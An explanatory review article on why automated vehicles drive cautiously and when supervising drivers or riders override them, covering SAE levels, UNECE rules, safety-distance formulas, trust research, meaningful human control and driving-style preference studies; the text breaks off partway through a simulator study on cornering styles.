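# When users override cautious automated vehicles: preferences, trust and oversight

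## Who can override an automated vehicle, and why its driving is cautious

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software controls the speed, the steering or both for sustained periods. Its driving policy is the part of the software that decides speed, gaps and manoeuvres. Many driving policies are conservative, meaning they keep larger safety margins, or follow traffic law more strictly, than the person inside would choose. A person who has a pedal, a wheel, a speed setting or a way to switch the automation off can override the policy, and drivers often do. Psychologists treat these overrides as evidence about trust, while philosophers and regulators ask what they mean for human control over machines. Engineers may not be able to tell from logged data whether a person overrode the automation because they disliked its driving style or because it made a mistake.

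*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case in which a driver overrode a Porsche's predictive cruise control on a real road. The system takes upcoming speed limits from a map and plans the car's speed to suit them. Before each of two successive lower limits, the car began to slow so that it would pass the sign at exactly the new speed. Four times, the driver pressed the accelerator and let go, and the car went back to slowing down. The driver wrote in a note that they would have preferred later, smoother braking.

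The cruise control was working as Porsche's engineers intended. The driver simply wanted something else and had a pedal with which to get it.

### Supervising drivers and riders

Not everyone in an automated vehicle has that pedal. The usual classification comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that can drive everywhere), defined by the roles of the human and the system. At Level 1 the system handles either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the human is still the driver at both levels. SAE (2021) says in a chart that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". Someone who stops watching the road under cruise control is neglecting the job of driving but is still the driver.

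At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within certain limits and never needs a human to take over, so the vehicle may have no pedals or steering wheel. At Level 3, the person in the driving seat may stop driving but must take control if the system prompts them to, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*.

The two positions that matter most for overriding are supervising driver and rider. A supervising driver sits in the driving seat, must watch the road, and is responsible for the driving while the automation steers or controls speed. The Porsche commuter was a supervising driver, as is anyone using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which TechSpot reported in August 2026 is a Level 2 system despite its name. A rider has no driving duty and usually no driving controls. The best-known examples are customers of Waymo, which runs Level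 4 taxis within mapped areas. People call both supervising drivers and riders passengers, although only supervising drivers can press the accelerator.

| Means | Supervising driver | Rider in a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Speeds the car up; automation resumes on release | None |
| Brake | Slows the car and ends speed control until the driver restarts it | None |
| Steering wheel | Takes over the steering | Off-limits or absent |
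| Speed and gap settings | Change how the automation drives | Usually none |
| Cancellation | Immediate, by button, lever or brake | A request to pull over; the vehicle picks the place |
| Destination | New route | New destination or extra stop |
| Outside help | Not part of driving | Call to the operator's support staff |

The different treatment of the two pedals is deliberate. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs the approval of Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. Under the original text, to which the United Nations (2025) has since circulated amendments, a driver who brakes harder than the system ends its control of speed until they take a separate action to restore it. A driver who accelerates harder than the system takes over only while pressing the pedal. Because this override is easy to repeat, a driver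 who wants to go faster may produce many short overrides in the data, while one who wants to go slower produces a single long one. The driver must also be able to override the steering with an effort of at most 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

Manufacturers also provide controls for adjusting or cancelling the automation. Porsche's lever lets the driver raise or lower the set speed, for example by 5 km/h, but the adjustment ends when the speed limit next changes. The manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* includes the statement "You are driving Model S at all times." It lists three ways to cancel (braking, using a scroll button on the wheel, or steering by hand) and suggests pressing the accelerator lightly if the car doesn't set off again from a stop sign or traffic light. Tesla's system also has named speed profiles, an example of the driving modes that several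 manufacturers sell.

There may be exceptions to this. In September 2026, Gear Live (2026) relayed an account of a new Tesla function that steers around an obstacle when braking alone would not prevent a crash. According to this account, during the manoeuvre the accelerator does nothing, the brake slows the car without cancelling the evasion, and only firm steering against the car cancels it. The report is second-hand, but if it is right, the supervising driver's overrides do not work as usual for a second or two.

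A rider has much less control. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, a rider can adjust the temperature and music, call support, or tap a button to make the car look for a safe place to pull over, but "all other controls are off-limits." Riders can also change the destination or add stops mid-trip, though Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* notes that nearly all of these tools are indirect. Li (2026), in *Gemini comes to Waymo for assistance and cabin controls*, reports that the voice assistant Waymo introduced in July 2026 can pass on a request to pull over but can't control the car's movement or routing. Riders can therefore decide where the trip goes and whether it continues, but not how fast the car takes a bend or how closely it follows another vehicle.

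The gap is most serious when the vehicle drives too boldly. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) describes a San Francisco man whose taxi drove through the cones at roadworks on Highway 101 and sped up. A supervising driver would have braked, but the passenger could only ask the car to stop.

### Preference overrides and necessary overrides

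Every automated system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and situations its makers built it to handle. The Porsche function's domain covers speed limits, bends, roundabouts and following another car, but not red lights or giving way to crossing traffic, where the driver has to brake. Domains can also shrink suddenly. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents, and that the company then suspended interstate driving across the country.

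An override is necessary when the system has erred or has met a situation outside the domain it was built for. In a preference override, the system is working as its makers intended, but the driver wants it to drive differently. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), a study of commuters in Porsches, found three main reasons for intervening: the car was leaving its domain, its map or sensors had supplied wrong information, or the driver preferred a different way of driving. The first two reasons make an override necessary.

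An accelerator press can look the same in vehicle data whether the driver is correcting an error or acting on a preference. The presses before the lower speed limit were preference overrides if the map was right, but corrections if the map still held a limit that the road authority had removed months earlier. Similarly, when the radar still treats a car that has turned off the road as an obstacle, a driver who presses the accelerator to get moving again looks impatient in the data. Earlier researchers had tried to infer drivers' reasons from vehicle data and found the results ambiguous, which is why the Porsche commuters had to dictate a note after every intervention.

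Even a driver's own note records only what the driver believed. A car may slow for a cyclist whom the driver has not noticed, and the driver may then press the accelerator, honestly believing that the system has made a mistake. The driver would describe that override as necessary, although an engineer with the sensor log would consider it a dangerous error.

Users do not always want the car to go faster. Some of the same commuters braked or lowered the set speed because the car took a turn faster than they liked. Whether driving is too cautious depends on the driver, the car and the stretch of road, so the same driving policy can be too cautious at a roundabout but not at the next corner.

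### Where the caution comes from

The simplest reason for an automated vehicle's caution is the law. The Porsche function keeps its whole speed plan within the speed limit. It slows early enough to reach a lower limit at the sign, and accelerates for a higher limit only after passing the sign. If the limit drops from 100 to 70 km/h and the car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², it must begin about 197 m before the sign. A driver who started the same braking at the sign would save about three seconds but break the law for 197 m. Many drivers do something like this every day, and to them the car seems to brake for no reason.

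UNECE's rules for Level 2 systems lead drivers who want to exceed the speed limit to override the system repeatedly. When the system detects a limit lower than its set speed, it must automatically lower its maximum speed to that limit, though the manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject the change first. The driver can set a higher speed by hand, but the manufacturer may not offer a standing offset, such as "always 5 km/h over". A driver who likes to travel at 5 km/h over the limit therefore has to set that speed again after each lower limit.

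Operators of driverless taxis make the same choice openly. Waymo describes its system as "designed to be cautious and defensive" and warns new riders in its guide that its cars follow the rules and that the extra care may make the trip longer.

A second source of caution is uncertainty about what the sensors have missed and what other people will do next. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h behind a lorry on a motorway with a limit of 130, and its sensors detect nothing in the next lane. The UNECE rule requires the system to assume that a vehicle is approaching in that lane at 130 km/h from the edge of its rearward sensor range. The car may move out only if this imagined vehicle could avoid coming too close by braking at no more than 3 m/s². The rule also assumes that 0.4 seconds pass before the braking starts and that the final gap is at least the distance the slower car travels in one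 second, so the car needs about 60 m behind it to change lanes. A system whose rear sensors reach only 50 m has to stay behind the lorry, even if its driver can see in the mirror that the road is clear for half a kilometre.

Comfort limits also slow the car, especially in bends. The Porsche function chooses a cornering speed that its makers consider pleasant, which on a winding road may be well below the legal limit. For ordinary lane-keeping in cars, UNECE caps the sideways acceleration that a manufacturer may specify at 3 m/s², with higher values allowed under extra conditions. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, 3 m/s² corresponds to 62 km/h, and a manufacturer that prefers a gentler 2 m/s² has to slow the car to 51 km/h. The cap is partly for safety, since the driver must be able to regain control if the steering assistance stops, but the driver notices that the car slows down more than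 they would.

Liability may also encourage cautious driving. A manufacturer whose software causes a crash may face legal liability and damage to its reputation, while the user bears the delays caused by caution, so the manufacturer has a reason to choose wider margins than the user would. This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest thing to an admission is in Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model*, a supplier's sales case that promotes a formal safety rule as a future "seal of safety" that would let car manufacturers limit the risk of putting automated vehicles on public roads. The motive should also be stronger for driverless taxis than for Level 2 cars, where UNECE leaves responsibility with the driver.

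### The minimum following distance

Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, published a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that defines caution numerically. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases the rule on the duty of care in negligence law, under which a person must take reasonable care when doing things that could harm others. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. But a car can avoid causing a crash. For a car following another in a single lane, this means keeping enough distance to stop in time if the leader suddenly brakes hard.

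They take the worst case in stages. The leader brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. For a short response time the follower does not react, and may even be accelerating. It then brakes at no less than some guaranteed rate until it stops. The minimum safe distance is the length of road that the follower needs for all this, minus the length that the leader covers while stopping:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \,\right]_+$$

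Here $v_r$ is the rear car's speed, $v_f$ is the front car's speed, and $\rho$ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during the response time and then brakes by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, while the front car brakes by at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The plus sign on the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero. Whenever the real gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car has one response time to react and must then brake until it has stopped or the gap is safe again.

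Now suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at a worst-case 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s, the rear car covers 10 m at its present speed, another 0.25 m through acceleration, and 55.1 m while stopping from 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum distance is about 40 m, which at 20 m/s is a time gap of 2.0 s. With a response time of 1 s, the minimum distance rises to 56.5 m, or 2.8 s.

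Human drivers mostly keep closer than that. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean gap of 1.42 s on highways and 2.07 s on local roads. The faster-reacting automated car would keep about the same distance as people do on local roads, but noticeably more than they do on highways. The slower-reacting one would leave twice the average highway gap. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) fitted a curve to 1,341 car-following episodes from NGSIM, a public traffic dataset. The most common values were near 1.3 s, and on the fitted curve roughly three-quarters of the episodes fall below 2.0 s and more than nine in ten below 2.8 s. *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic*, an older analysis, found peaks at 0.8 and 1.8 s in free-flowing traffic and a significant share of vehicles under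 one second.

The human figures are mostly averages, while $d_{\min}$ is a minimum, so a car that obeyed the formula would usually drive somewhat further back than the calculated distance. But an automated car at 2.0 s is close to what drivers are taught, and it seems timid because most drivers around it leave a shorter gap than they were taught to. The 2019 paper notes that several American driver-training programmes consider gaps under 2 s hard to keep safely, and that the recommended gap in Germany is 1.8 s, with fines below 0.9 s.

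How timid it seems also depends on the values chosen for the formula. Most of the 40 m comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car is guaranteed to. If engineers could guarantee 8 m/s² for the rear car as well, the distance would fall to about 13 m, or 0.6 s, which is closer than most people would find comfortable. If they assumed instead that the front car could stop instantly, it would rise to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wanted a rule that would permit agile driving. They warned that a very high value for the leader's braking leads to "extremely defensive driving", and argued that regulators should settle the values. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the car-following rule prevents collisions. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, and a theorem prover cannot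 determine how hard another car will actually brake.

Not all cars on sale keep such distances. UNECE allows Level 2 cars to follow at gaps of less than 2 s if the system either displays the gap setting permanently or notifies the driver when it is first switched on. The following distance is therefore often partly the supervising driver's choice.

### What the driver gains by going faster

The time a user wants to save by overriding this caution is often small. A 10 km trip takes 450 seconds at 80 km/h and 409 seconds at 88 km/h, so driving 10% faster saves about 41 seconds. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the faster car carries 21% more energy into any crash and, at the same braking rate, needs 21% more road to stop once the brakes are on. The extra energy endangers the driver, but also pedestrians and people in other cars, who gain nothing from the faster trip.

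Following more closely saves even less time. A driver who closes the gap from 2.8 s to 1.4 s behind a car travelling at a steady speed arrives 1.4 s earlier, whether the trip is 1 km or 100 km long. Drivers who override a cautious car to close a gap are therefore very unlikely to be doing it to save time.

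## Theories of conflict, trust and control

If drivers who close a gap save almost no time, they must have some other reason for overriding the car. They may doubt that it is driving well, or they may trust it completely and still want it to drive differently. Most psychological research on automation is about the first of these reasons.

### Trust and self-confidence

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field much of its vocabulary. Misuse means relying on automation too much, as when a supervising driver watches a film while the car steers. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation, as when a driver leaves a capable system switched off. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without proper regard for the people who have to work with the result. Pressing the accelerator of a cautious car looks like a mild case of disuse, but it could also result from abuse if the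 manufacturer never considered how drivers would react to the car's pace.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, connected misuse and disuse to trust. They define trust as the attitude that the automation will help the user reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust it more than that tend to misuse it, and people who trust it less tend to disuse it. Trust can also be specific to one function, so a driver who trusts the car's lane-keeping but not its cornering should override it only in bends.

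Trust is only one of the things that lead users to override automation. Lee and See also list workload, perceived risk and the effort of switching the automation on, and they emphasise self-confidence. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to leave the automation running. A common shorthand is that people take control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust.

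If the shorthand is right, drivers should override most on roads they know well. Lee and See cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Drivers should also sometimes override when the car's performance gives them no reason to. Lee and See cite another study in which researchers modelled an automatic system on people's own behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as they did, and people still had more confidence in themselves than in the system.

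Trust takes time to change. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can describe the process. In its simplest form, this is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T^{*} - T}{\tau}$$

where $T$ is the user's present trust, $T^{*}$ is the level at which trust would settle if the automation kept performing as it does now, and $\tau$ is a time constant. If a driver's time constant were ten trips, they would regain about 63% of the trust they had lost to a fault within ten trips of its repair, and 95% within thirty. In a simulated plant, an equation of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automatic controls. Recovery can stall, though, because people learn about this kind of automation mainly by using it. A driver who finds the car too bold and brakes before every bend never discovers whether it would have slowed down enough.

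Overrides caused by distrust should therefore become rarer after an engineer fixes the fault, at least among drivers who keep using the system. A driver who considers the car safe but slow, however, has no lost trust to regain, so making the car more reliable would not reduce their overrides. Unless they get used to the pace, they should press the accelerator as often on later trips as on the first. Lee and See also report that a small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one. A car that is always slow may therefore annoy its driver without losing much of their trust, while one that brakes erratically loses it quickly.

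Their definition of trust depends on whether the driver expects the car to help achieve a goal, which makes it hard to measure distrust separately from dissatisfaction. If the goal is to arrive unharmed, a driver who finds the car safe but slow trusts it. If the goal is to be at work by nine, the same driver doubts that the car will help and so, by definition, distrusts it. Someone answering a questionnaire item such as "I trust this car" could have either goal in mind. It seems clearer to use "trust" only for beliefs about how safely and competently the car drives, and to call other complaints dissatisfaction.

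Drivers may also distrust a car's purpose while trusting its performance. Lee and See treat these as separate bases of trust, along with the user's understanding of how the automation works. For example, a driver might suspect that the car brakes early to protect its manufacturer from lawsuits, yet fully trust its brakes. Trust might also make some overrides more likely, since a driver who is sure the car would brake for an obstacle may press the accelerator more freely.

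In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) distinguishes between reported trust, the intention to delegate, actual use and the ability to resume driving, and notes that passengers may rate a car favourably while trying to get round its refusal to speed. The self-confidence rule does not account for such passengers. Much of the evidence for it comes from industrial plants, where the operator and the automatic controller presumably have the same target, whereas a driver and a cautious car may have different ones.

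### Conflicts of information and conflicts of goals

In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) at Ulm University in Germany define conflict as the extent to which drivers perceive that the outcome they want differs from the one the vehicle is pursuing. They draw on interdependence theory, which social psychologists use to describe people whose outcomes depend on one another. The theory also covers how much power drivers think they have over the outcome, how much that outcome depends on both parties, how well each party knows what the other wants, and whether current behaviour will affect later encounters.

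Supervising drivers and riders differ most in power. Both may perceive the same conflict when a car crawls behind a bus, but only the supervising driver can end it by pressing a pedal. A rider's conflict should instead show up in complaints, low ratings, requests to pull over or a decision to take another taxi next time. We therefore cannot judge how content riders are from a lack of overrides. The effect on later encounters could also matter, because a driver who believes that the car learns from overrides has an extra reason to make them.

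Lee and See point out that automation embodies the intentions of its designers. Since a car has no intentions of its own, a driver annoyed at a cautious one is in conflict with the engineers who chose its driving policy, and sometimes with the legislators who set the speed limit.

Woide, Stiegemeier and Baumann (2019), in *A Methodical Approach to Examine Conflicts*, assumed that conflicts have two causes. The vehicle may act on information the driver cannot get, such as when its radar detects a clear road through fog, or it may drive more cautiously than the driver thinks necessary. They reproduced both in a simulator and found no significant correlation between drivers' acceptance of automation and their decisions to take over, but with only 29 participants they could easily have missed a modest one.

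An explanation can fix a driver's lack of information. If the car slows for a cyclist whom the driver has not noticed, a display that shows the cyclist should remove the wish to override. The driver must be able to check the explanation, however, since Woide and colleagues (2022) found that only verifiable information reduced conflict. Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Psychological Conflict-Handling Strategies for Highly Automated Vehicles*, observe that such remedies assume that the driver and the vehicle have compatible goals. A driver who wants to exceed the speed limit usually knows the limit, so repeating it is unlikely to help, and somebody has to decide which goal prevails. In their experiment, none of eleven persuasion strategies substantially increased compliance.

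One way to tell the two kinds of conflict apart is to ask whether the user would still want to override after learning all the information the car's software had. If so, the conflict is about goals. But this test does not cover cases where the user has better information than the car. For example, a car may stay behind a lorry because its rear sensors cannot reach as far as the driver can see in the mirror. Telling the driver about the sensors would explain the delay but would not make it more sensible.

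| Source of the conflict | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The car has information that the user lacks | It slows for a cyclist whom the driver has not noticed | An explanation that the driver can check |
| The user has information that the car lacks | Its map still contains a speed limit that no longer applies | A way for the driver to correct it |
| They have the same information but use different safety margins | It stays behind a slow vehicle on a clear road | A different driving mode, or an override |
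| They have the same information but incompatible goals | It keeps to 50 km/h when the user wants 60 | A decision about whose goal prevails |

If the account is right, good explanations should reduce overrides in the cyclist case but have little effect in the speeding case. Researchers can test this. Real overrides may combine conflicts of information and of goals. For example, a driver who speeds partly because they underestimate the danger might slow down on learning how much further the car would travel before stopping.

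### Whose reasons the car follows

Deciding whose goal prevails is a question about control, and philosophers set demanding conditions for control. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should stay in control of lethal decisions but had no detailed theory of what this required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and suggested that they could also apply to cars.

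A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its behaviour would have been different if those reasons or facts had been different, so getting the right result by coincidence is not enough. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had really learned to detect the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. A car that takes speed limits from a map has a similar weakness, since it follows the map even where the law has changed.

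The tracing condition requires that a system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when they crash, but we still hold them responsible because they chose to drink. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how tracing can fail in a partly automated car. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but uses terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver, who accepts it but badly overestimates the system.

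Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence the car's behaviour. The closest are intentions to brake, accelerate or steer, followed by plans, such as getting home, and then by social norms and laws. Closer reasons are typically the driver's, while the most distant belong to legislators or to society as a whole.

The scale shows why a car that responds to its pedals may still not be under meaningful human control. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry that was crossing the road, and the driver died. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it was responsive to his near reasons, but it failed to respond to his more distant intention to arrive safely. Its sensors did not recognise the lorry. The system also could not work out that the driver was not going to intervene, so it did not bring the car gradually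 to a stop.

Overrides mostly express near reasons. A driver who never overrides a car that already fits their plans may therefore have more control, in this sense, than one who presses the accelerator every few minutes. The theory is about how systems ought to work, so it does not predict how often people will override them. It does suggest that drivers would feel less in control when the car departs from their intentions, as some drivers reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026).

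### A late user and a car that keeps the limit

Suppose a parent is late to collect a child from a nursery 8 km away, and the car keeps to the limit of 50 km/h all the way. The trip takes 9.6 minutes. At 60 km/h it would take 8 minutes, so speeding would save 96 seconds.

The parent wants to arrive on time but also wants to avoid hitting anyone or paying a fine, so even a car that served only its user would have to favour some of the user's reasons over others. The people on the pavement have a reason to want the car to go slowly but cannot communicate it to the car. The legislator's speed limit partly represents that reason. A Level 2 car usually follows the legislator's reason until the parent presses the accelerator, and then follows the parent's. The parent cannot do this in a driverless taxi.

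Both designs could count as being under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, so long as they are human and relevant. A system need not always follow its operator if it sufficiently tracks the reasons of designers, legislators or others in the chain. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. Applying their theory to the parent's trip requires deciding which reasons are relevant, because the theory does not specify them.

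Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count in favour of an action, rather than just whatever reasons somebody happens to have. On this view, the parent's wish to speed does not count merely because the parent has it, whereas a medical emergency might. The paper also identifies a problem for the theory. Tracking can help decide who is responsible only if some reasons belong to particular people, such as a parent's special reason to care that their own child is waiting. Many consequentialists deny that such reasons exist, because they think everyone has the same reason to bring about the best outcome.

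The most natural argument for letting the parent speed is autonomy. It is the parent's trip, the parent faces the consequences of being late, and the engineers who designed the driving policy know nothing about the nursery. People also care about having a say, although Stampf and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to accept a car that blocked or overrode their input when safety was at stake. But autonomy mainly protects choices whose risks fall on the person choosing, so it is a good argument for letting the parent take a bend faster within the limit on an empty road, but a much weaker one for letting them drive at 60 past other people's children.

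A supervising driver can also appeal to responsibility. It seems unfair to blame someone for what a machine did if they could not change it. This is a very strong argument for a brake that always works. It is a weaker argument for an accelerator that always works, because nobody will hold the driver liable for a crash on the grounds that the car would not speed. Sometimes, though, caution creates the danger, as when a car joins a motorway too slowly, and the driver needs the power to correct it. The argument hardly applies to riders, who do not supervise the car.

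Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A parent who knew that the car would keep to the speed limit could have left earlier. A parent who found this out on the way has a fairer complaint, but it is about the manufacturer's disclosure and does not give them a right to speed.

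A driver's local knowledge can justify an override when their right to decide for themselves does not. If the sign shows 60 and the car's map lists 50, the parent is right and the car is wrong. However, the car may have information that the parent lacks, which is why Woide and colleagues (2019) doubted that the driver should always decide. Manufacturers could let drivers correct a particular fact, such as the limit on a sign, without letting them ignore the limit. The parent could not then override the limit because they are late, since being late does not make the car's information about the road wrong.

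The argument for refusing is that speeding puts people outside the car at extra risk, which they never agreed to. Suppose a child steps into the road, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a one-second delay. From 50 km/h, it stops in about 26 m. From 60 km/h, it is still travelling at about 41 km/h at that point. Speeding would save the parent only 96 seconds, so the extra risk seems a good enough reason for the car not to speed on its own, and for a driverless taxi to refuse a rider who asks it to.

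Defenders of the accelerator override can argue that it creates no new danger, because the law already lets the parent drive an ordinary car that doesn't stop them speeding. That is true of the car as a machine, but a manufacturer that offered to hold 60 in a 50 zone would be taking part in the offence in a way that the maker of an ordinary pedal is not.

A better objection to refusing is that it may not work. A supervising driver whose car did not respond to the accelerator could switch the automation off and drive at 60 manually. Stampf and colleagues warn that drivers who take over from automation may steer unsteadily and be less aware of the traffic around them. If many drivers did this, refusing could put the people on the pavement in more danger than responding to the pedal would.

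## Experiments in which people rate driving styles

In experiments, usually run in a simulator, people have experienced several driving styles and rated each one. Most participants liked a car that drove somewhat more gently than they did. Many engineers have assumed instead that people want a car to drive exactly as they do, which should leave them little reason to override it, and some have written software that learns a driving style from recordings of one driver. Liking a gentler car doesn't mean participants would like a conservative policy, because some of the "gentle" cars were bolder than many automated cars on sale are likely to be.

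### Students who did not recognise their own driving

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) sat 15 students at a table with a steering wheel and pedals, facing a projected road. The students drove a 9.6-mile course for 15 to 20 minutes. In a later session, they acted as passengers while an automated car repeated some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: the student's own, another student's, and a defensive and an aggressive style that the researchers created.

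The researchers did not tell the students that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot test had recognised their own driving by their struggles with the simulator's controls. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would want it for everyday use. The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score, which combined measures such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking point before a junction and the speed in turns.

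Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of four tests. On average, they preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was clear in only two tests: changing lanes around a slow car while another car approached quickly in the next lane, and stopping at a traffic light before turning left. In a simpler lane change, several students had left more room than the defensive car did but still preferred the defensive car, so their average choice was bolder than their own driving. One student complained that a recording "gave a lot of room", without realising it was their own.

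The overall result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treated about 60 choices as independent although only 15 people made them.

The students were also poor at recognising their own driving. In each test, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and the correlation between the defensiveness of the believed and preferred styles was 0.86. But 46% to 67% picked the wrong recording as their own, and the correlation between believed and actual defensiveness was only 0.40. Guessing among four recordings would be wrong 75% of the time, so the students did only somewhat better than chance.

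Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The high correlation could also have arisen if students liked a style and then assumed it was their own because it seemed sensible. In either case, an engineer who copied a user's real driving could easily produce a car that the user found too bold.

Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, compared 62 German drivers' questionnaire answers about their own driving with measurements of it on real roads. The answers correlated modestly with the measurements, mainly for how hard and how abruptly the drivers accelerated. A manufacturer might therefore learn from a questionnaire roughly whether a customer is a calm or a sporty driver, but not how that customer drives through bends.

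### People who preferred something familiar

Other researchers have found a preference for familiar driving. *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in an experiment by Griesche and colleagues (2016) preferred their own style. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) summarises work by Hartwich and colleagues (2018) in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. One possible reason is that older people drive slowly because they need more time to react, and would be happy to go faster if the car did the reacting.

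Vasile and colleagues ran a test on a motorway near Stuttgart with 42 Mercedes-Benz employees, none of whom worked on driver assistance. Each employee drove a Mercedes S-Class manually along the first half of the route, then drove back the way they would want an automated car to drive. They then rode the same route in the passenger seat of a second S-Class. The researchers presented this car as a Level 3 vehicle, but it had Level 2 assistance and a safety driver. It kept to speed limits, never exceeded 130 km/h, and followed other cars at time gaps of one to two seconds.

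The researchers scored each employee's driving from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), based on top speed, typical time gap, and the share of time spent speeding or less than a second behind another car. The automated car averaged 0.18 and the employees averaged 0.38. On a comfort scale from −3 to 3, the 23 employees who drove much like the car gave it an average of 2.26, while the 19 who drove more aggressively gave it 1.83. The researchers found no relationship between the difference in style and how safe the employees felt.

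This is weaker evidence for copying the user's driving style than it may seem. Everyone experienced the same defensive car, and nobody experienced one that drove more boldly than they did. The result shows that calm drivers were more comfortable in a calm car than bold drivers were, but not that any of them would have disliked a car gentler than themselves. Bold drivers may also be harder to please in general. The correlation between comfort and the difference between the driver's style and the car's was tiny (0.09), and the researchers again treated many ratings from the same people as separate evidence.

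On the drive back, the employees could demonstrate any style they liked. Their demonstrations averaged 0.36, which was not significantly different from their ordinary driving. But Basu and colleagues point out that people may be unable to demonstrate a style they would enjoy as passengers. Someone who has driven one way for twenty years may drive that way again when asked to show what they want.

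After the automated drive, 26 of the 42 employees chose the car's style as one they would want. The other 16 were less comfortable with how the car reacted to speed limits (an average of 1.36, against 2.36 among the 26), how hard it braked behind slower vehicles (0.79 against 2.26) and which lane it chose (−1.21 against 0.21). Some people who commented on lanes wanted to move left and go faster. The complaint about speed limits resembles that of the Porsche driver who wanted later, smoother braking before a sign.

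### Bends, rain and oncoming lorries

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, studied cornering and lane position using a full car cabin on a moving platform, surrounded by a 270-degree screen. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 each rode along a simulated 5 km country road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming lorries, in dry weather and in rain.

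The car had four driving styles. The researchers based three of them on measurements of real drivers: a "passive" style, a "sportive" style, and a "rail" style that aimed for the centre of the lane. The fourth replayed the participant's own steering. The passive car limited its sideways acceleration to 3.9 m/s² and the sportive car to 5.7 m/s², which correspond to about 71 and 86 km/h on a bend with a radius of 100 m. When passing a lorry, the passive car aimed for a position 22 cm to the right of the lane's centre, while the sportive car moved over by 1 cm.

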